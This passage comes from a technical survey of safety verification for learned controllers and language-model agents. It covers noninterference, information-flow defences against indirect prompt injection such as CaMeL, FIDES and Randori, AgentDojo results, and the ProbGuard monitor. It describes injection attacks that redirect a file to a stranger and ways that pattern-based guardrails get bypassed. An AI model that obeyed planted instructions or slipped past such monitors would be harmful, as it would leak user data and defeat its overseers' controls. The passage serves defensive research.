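3. Fit a statistical model to recorded transitions. Extra inputs represent where in the fibre the system is, and the model's predictions over all their values, plus an error allowance, cover g(z).
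4. Divide the latent space into cells and check whether every possible path from each cell reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

If a cell passes, every full state in it reaches the goal safely, with confidence at least 1 − δ, where Reed and colleagues set δ to 0.00001. A cell that doesn't pass may be unsafe or undecided.

In the largest test, a neural network steered a simulated robot around obstacles using 24 distance readings and the direction to its goal. With the robot's position, the system had 26 dimensions, which the encoder reduced to two. Building the grid of cells and transitions took about 105 minutes, and the method verified about 48% of the latent space. Near one obstacle, a safe run and an unsafe run started from the same cell. The method could not verify this cell, whereas averaging the runs might have made it look acceptable.

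In a six-dimensional test without obstacles, the method verified the entire latent space. When the researchers divided the original six dimensions into cells instead, the computation took 51 minutes and verified only states already in the goal.

The guarantee requires a fully observed, noise-free system. The designer also has to know how sharply the latent dynamics can vary and have enough data to learn the extra inputs. The confidence of 1 − δ covers the mapping of regions in the second step but not the chance that these assumptions are wrong. The robot's neural network is part of f, so retraining it would require collecting new data and repeating the verification.

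Two papers from late 2026 address systems with noise. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* estimates a finite model from data and uses it to calculate the probability of meeting the requirement. With enough samples, this probability is, with high confidence, within an error limit of the real one, and the designer can adjust that limit. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* instead uses a simulation relation to obtain a lower bound. If the controller meets the requirement with probability 0.95 in the abstract model, the corresponding controller meets it with probability at least 0.95 in the real system. This holds only if the model's sets of possible probabilities cover the system's behaviour.

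### Comparing the guarantees

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that most of the methods it covers work on an abstraction of the policy and its environment. To interpret a guarantee, a designer therefore has to know what the abstraction preserves. The table compares the main methods above.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | What it leaves unchecked |
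|---|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation (Spork and colleagues) | a known ε for a fixed policy | probabilities over n steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ | other policies; long deployments, unless ε is tiny |
| Distance bound (Tran and colleagues) | correct linear equations | outputs differ by at most δ | whether the equations describe the real machine |
| Transferred barrier (Bousias and colleagues) | a suitable measure of mismatch | the system stays in a reduced safe set while the filter finds acceptable commands | whether an acceptable command always exists |
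| Learned latent model (Delgrange and colleagues) | a stable long-run distribution; no latent that mixes hazards and safe states | a limit on the average gap in discounted risk | rare states; other policies; distant hazards |
| Simulated futures (Goodall and Belardinelli) | a small model error in every state; a fully trained backup | an estimate of near-term risk with known error and confidence | whether the model is that accurate; hazards beyond the horizon |
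| Latent verification (Reed and colleagues) | full observation; no noise; a fixed controller; a limit on how sharply the dynamics vary | every state in a verified cell reaches the goal safely, with confidence at least 1 − δ | undecided cells; whether the assumed limit is correct |
| Data-driven simulation relation (*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*) | sets of probabilities that cover the real behaviour | a lower bound on the probability of meeting the requirement | variables missing from the recorded state |

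## Does the separation hold for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that read email or make payments. The program adds each tool's result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. Developers often place a safety monitor, called a guardrail, between the model and its tools to check each proposed call against rules, for example that the agent may read files but not delete them.

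A guardrail of this kind keeps the tool's name and arguments and drops almost everything the agent has read. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so a sentence in an email can change what the agent does next, even though emails and web pages look like task data, much as a robot's load does. Putting such a sentence there on purpose is called indirect prompt injection.

Even the tool call can be hard to judge from its text. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) point out that some coding agents check each command against a list of text patterns. A command can start another program, and the patterns don't cover what that program does.

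### One tool call, two histories

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email and then send the budget file to the accountant. The agent reads the email, writes the summary and proposes this call:

```
send_file(file = "budget", to = "kim@example.com")
```

If the address came from the user's contact list, the call is harmless. But if the contact list gives a different address for the accountant and Kim's address appears only in the email, the file may go to a stranger.

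Both histories belong to the same fibre because the guardrail receives the same call in each. If its rules allow files to go to outside addresses, it lets the leak through, and if they don't, it also stops the user from sending the file to the accountant.

The hazard is that the file goes to someone the user didn't choose. A guardrail can't measure what the user wanted, but a program can record where the address came from, which is useful evidence of it. The shields in the warehouse didn't need this kind of evidence, because a loaded robot that keeps driving near the ledge is equally likely to fall whatever made it keep driving.

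### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a condition called noninterference that applies here. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can change what the other later observes, as restated in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992).

The definition compares two runs. One contains a full sequence of actions α. The other contains purge(α, v), which is the same sequence without the actions of anyone who must not influence party v. The system is secure if every later action a by v produces the same output in both:

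output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

Here s₀ is the starting state. For the email agent, purging removes the email. The summary may change, because the user asked for a summary of that email, but the file must still go to the same person.

Nobody can test every sequence, so Rushby gives conditions that a designer can check one step at a time. The designer groups together the states that look the same to v, and then checks that

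- states in the same group give the same output for each of v's actions;
- each action takes states in the same group to states that also share a group;
- an action by a party that must not influence v leaves the system in the same group.

The first two conditions resemble bisimulation, which also requires states in a group to match now and after each step. The third forbids influence. Simão and colleagues' construction follows the arrows in a graph back from the hazard and keeps every variable it reaches. Noninterference requires that the arrows leading back from a protected action never reach untrusted data. A shield designer who finds such an arrow adds the variable it comes from to the shield, while an agent designer tries to remove the influence it represents. The email affects the tool call through the model's own decisions, so the agent designer's graph must include those decisions,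 which Simão and colleagues' graph leaves out.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nobody interferes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore compare probabilities. They let untrusted data affect whether a run finishes, since a defence may have to stop it, but nothing else that the policy protects. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that a run finishes with protected outcome q, given two different emails. Their condition is that some function ω satisfies

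μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Suppose the agent sends the file to the accountant with probability 0.95 after one email and 0.90 after a second, and otherwise stops. Setting ω to 0.95 for the accountant meets the condition. If the second email instead made the agent send the file to a stranger with probability 0.90, ω would have to add up to at least 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, so the condition would fail.

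Garby and colleagues prove that every program in their agent language meets this condition as long as it doesn't deliberately relabel untrusted data as trusted. The proof checker Lean has verified the result. Developers still have to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

### Tracking where text came from

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes defences that track information flow from those that check tool calls against a policy. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does both. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

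1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model does the reading. This model has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter records which sources each value depends on, and checks this record against the policy before each tool call.

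For the email task, the program might be:

```
email   = read_latest_email()
summary = reader_model("Summarise this", email)
address = find_contact("accountant")
send_file(file = "budget", to = address)
```

The email can change the summary, but it can't add a tool call or change where the address comes from. If the planning model had written a program that took the address from the email, the interpreter would have recorded this, and the policy could have blocked the call. Untrusted data can still determine which branch a program takes, but only among branches that the planning model wrote.

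*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the agent plan as it goes. Each piece of data carries a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text that combines them.

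With labels alone, everything the model wrote after reading one untrusted email would be labelled untrusted, and the policy would block every sensitive call. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names. A policy for sending messages can then require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body.

Neither system guarantees that the summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues note that an email could cause the reading model to produce an empty summary.

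The tracking can also be incomplete. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive in practice, so for secrets they prove a weaker property that covers data passed directly into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent used. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. A gap like this has the same effect as a missing arrow in a designer's dependency graph.

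### Security and completed tasks

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. Recent models resist many of its standard attacks without added defences. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on the Slack tasks, all four models resisted all 105 attacks with the policies switched off. This is weak evidence of safety, because an automated attacker built by OpenAI consistently got past the defences of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

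Zhou and colleagues therefore also simulated the worst case by forcing the model to follow every planted instruction it read. In their system, ELBA, the agent writes programs that a type checker must accept. When the agent reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. The table shows the results of 735 attacked runs per model.

| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
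|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 100% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 100% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84% | 100% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 100% | 67% | 40% |

The model obeyed every attack. The policies stopped all of them but also blocked a large share of legitimate work. Such a policy can still be useful if people supervise the agent, because the user has to review only the calls it blocks.

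Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks. Randori can endorse data, which means relabelling it as trusted, but the planning model has to write each endorsement into the program before it encounters any untrusted text. The comparison used one model, MiMo-v2.5, which attempted each task three times.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
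|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, with endorsement | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, without endorsement | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the differences in completion are uncertain. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so endorsement can't explain all of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policies on.

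In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. Locking the program before the agent reads any untrusted text is usually enough to stop these attacks. The labels matter in the remaining third, where the program already contains the calls the attacker needs.

### Tasks that become impossible

In three of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and act on its contents, for example by making a payment. Without endorsement, no plan can do this under a policy that requires trusted payment details. In another example, from Garby and colleagues, a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The user wants untrusted text to determine where the money goes, which the policy forbids.

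Other tasks need the agent to look at the data before it can plan. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Sending someone the three latest emails meets this definition, but creating a calendar event only if one of those emails requests a meeting does not. They classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as dependent on the data, and 16 of these are banking or Slack tasks.

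An agent can do some of these tasks even if very little information reaches the planning model. In the calendar example, the reading model outputs only yes or no to indicate whether there is a meeting request. An attacker who controls the emails can flip that answer but can't pass on an instruction. A choice among n fixed options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight carries at most three. Limiting the output this way doesn't help with a task such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the text has to specify the work.

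Endorsement makes more tasks possible but reopens the path that the policy had closed. Across three models, Randori resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels couldn't distinguish the attacker's instructions from the ones the user wanted the agent to follow, because both would have come from the same file.

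### When one agent instructs another

A guarantee for each agent doesn't automatically cover a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied a coordinating agent that delegates to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator can insert text from a tool's result into its message to another agent, which treats the whole message as the user's instructions. The text loses the label that marked it as untrusted. The dependency analysis is correct within each agent but omits the dependency between agents.

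The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered completion for these two models by less than one further point. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on what data each tool may receive, so these figures don't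 include the loss such policies would cause.

### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour

Information-flow control doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. A household robot can leave a stove on even if no one has planted an instruction. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, tries to predict such accidents from records of the agent's past behaviour.

The designer first writes a safety rule, such as "the agent must not leave the kitchen for ten minutes while the stove is on". ProbGuard takes the yes-or-no conditions from this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. The program counts how often the agent moved between these states in recorded runs, and estimates the probability of moving from i to j as

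(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Adding 1 gives possible but unrecorded moves a nonzero probability. ProbGuard uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ.

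In simulated household tasks with an older model, GPT-4o mini, 40.6% of unmonitored runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. Stopping the agent whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but only 10.4% of runs then completed the task. Warning the agent and letting it replan worked better overall: 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% completed the task.

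In a driving simulator, ProbGuard predicted every violation in the seven test scenarios. It raised no false alarms on safe drives with θ at 0.3, but raised one on every safe drive with θ at 0.7.

### What the learned chain assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with confidence at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per task, so they show that the monitor can be useful but don't guarantee that its estimates are this accurate.

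Even unlimited data would not correct the error from an abstraction that merged the wrong states. The proof assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain, meaning that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse abstraction can break this assumption and that their guarantee doesn't cover the resulting error.

Their stove example breaks it. The abstract state "stove on, agent away, limit not reached" includes an agent that left a moment ago and one that left nine minutes ago. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of returning in each minute, and the run ends when it does. When it leaves, the probability that it will stay away for ten minutes is

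0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

After nine minutes, this probability has risen to 0.8. A chain learned from many such runs gives about 0.11 throughout, because both situations are the same abstract state. The monitor never intervenes with θ at 0.7, and intervenes as soon as the agent leaves with θ at 0.9. Neither setting produces a warning that depends on how long the agent has been away. A countdown would solve this, and Wang and colleagues use one for traffic rules with a deadline.

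The conditions also leave out whether the agent has another errand, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. The errand isn't part of the safety rule, but it makes the agent more likely to leave the kitchen. ProbGuard forecasts what the agent will do, so it needs the variables that affect the agent's choices. For a language model, these can include anything in the text it has read. If the records include runs with and without an errand, the chain learns an average that depends on the proportion of each, as the shield at the ledge did.

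A prompt injection is an extreme case of such a change, because the attacker chooses the text to make a rare action likely. If none of the recorded runs contained a planted instruction, the chain would give a very low probability to the agent sending a file to a stranger. Adding ordinary runs would lower the estimate further without making the agent any harder to attack.
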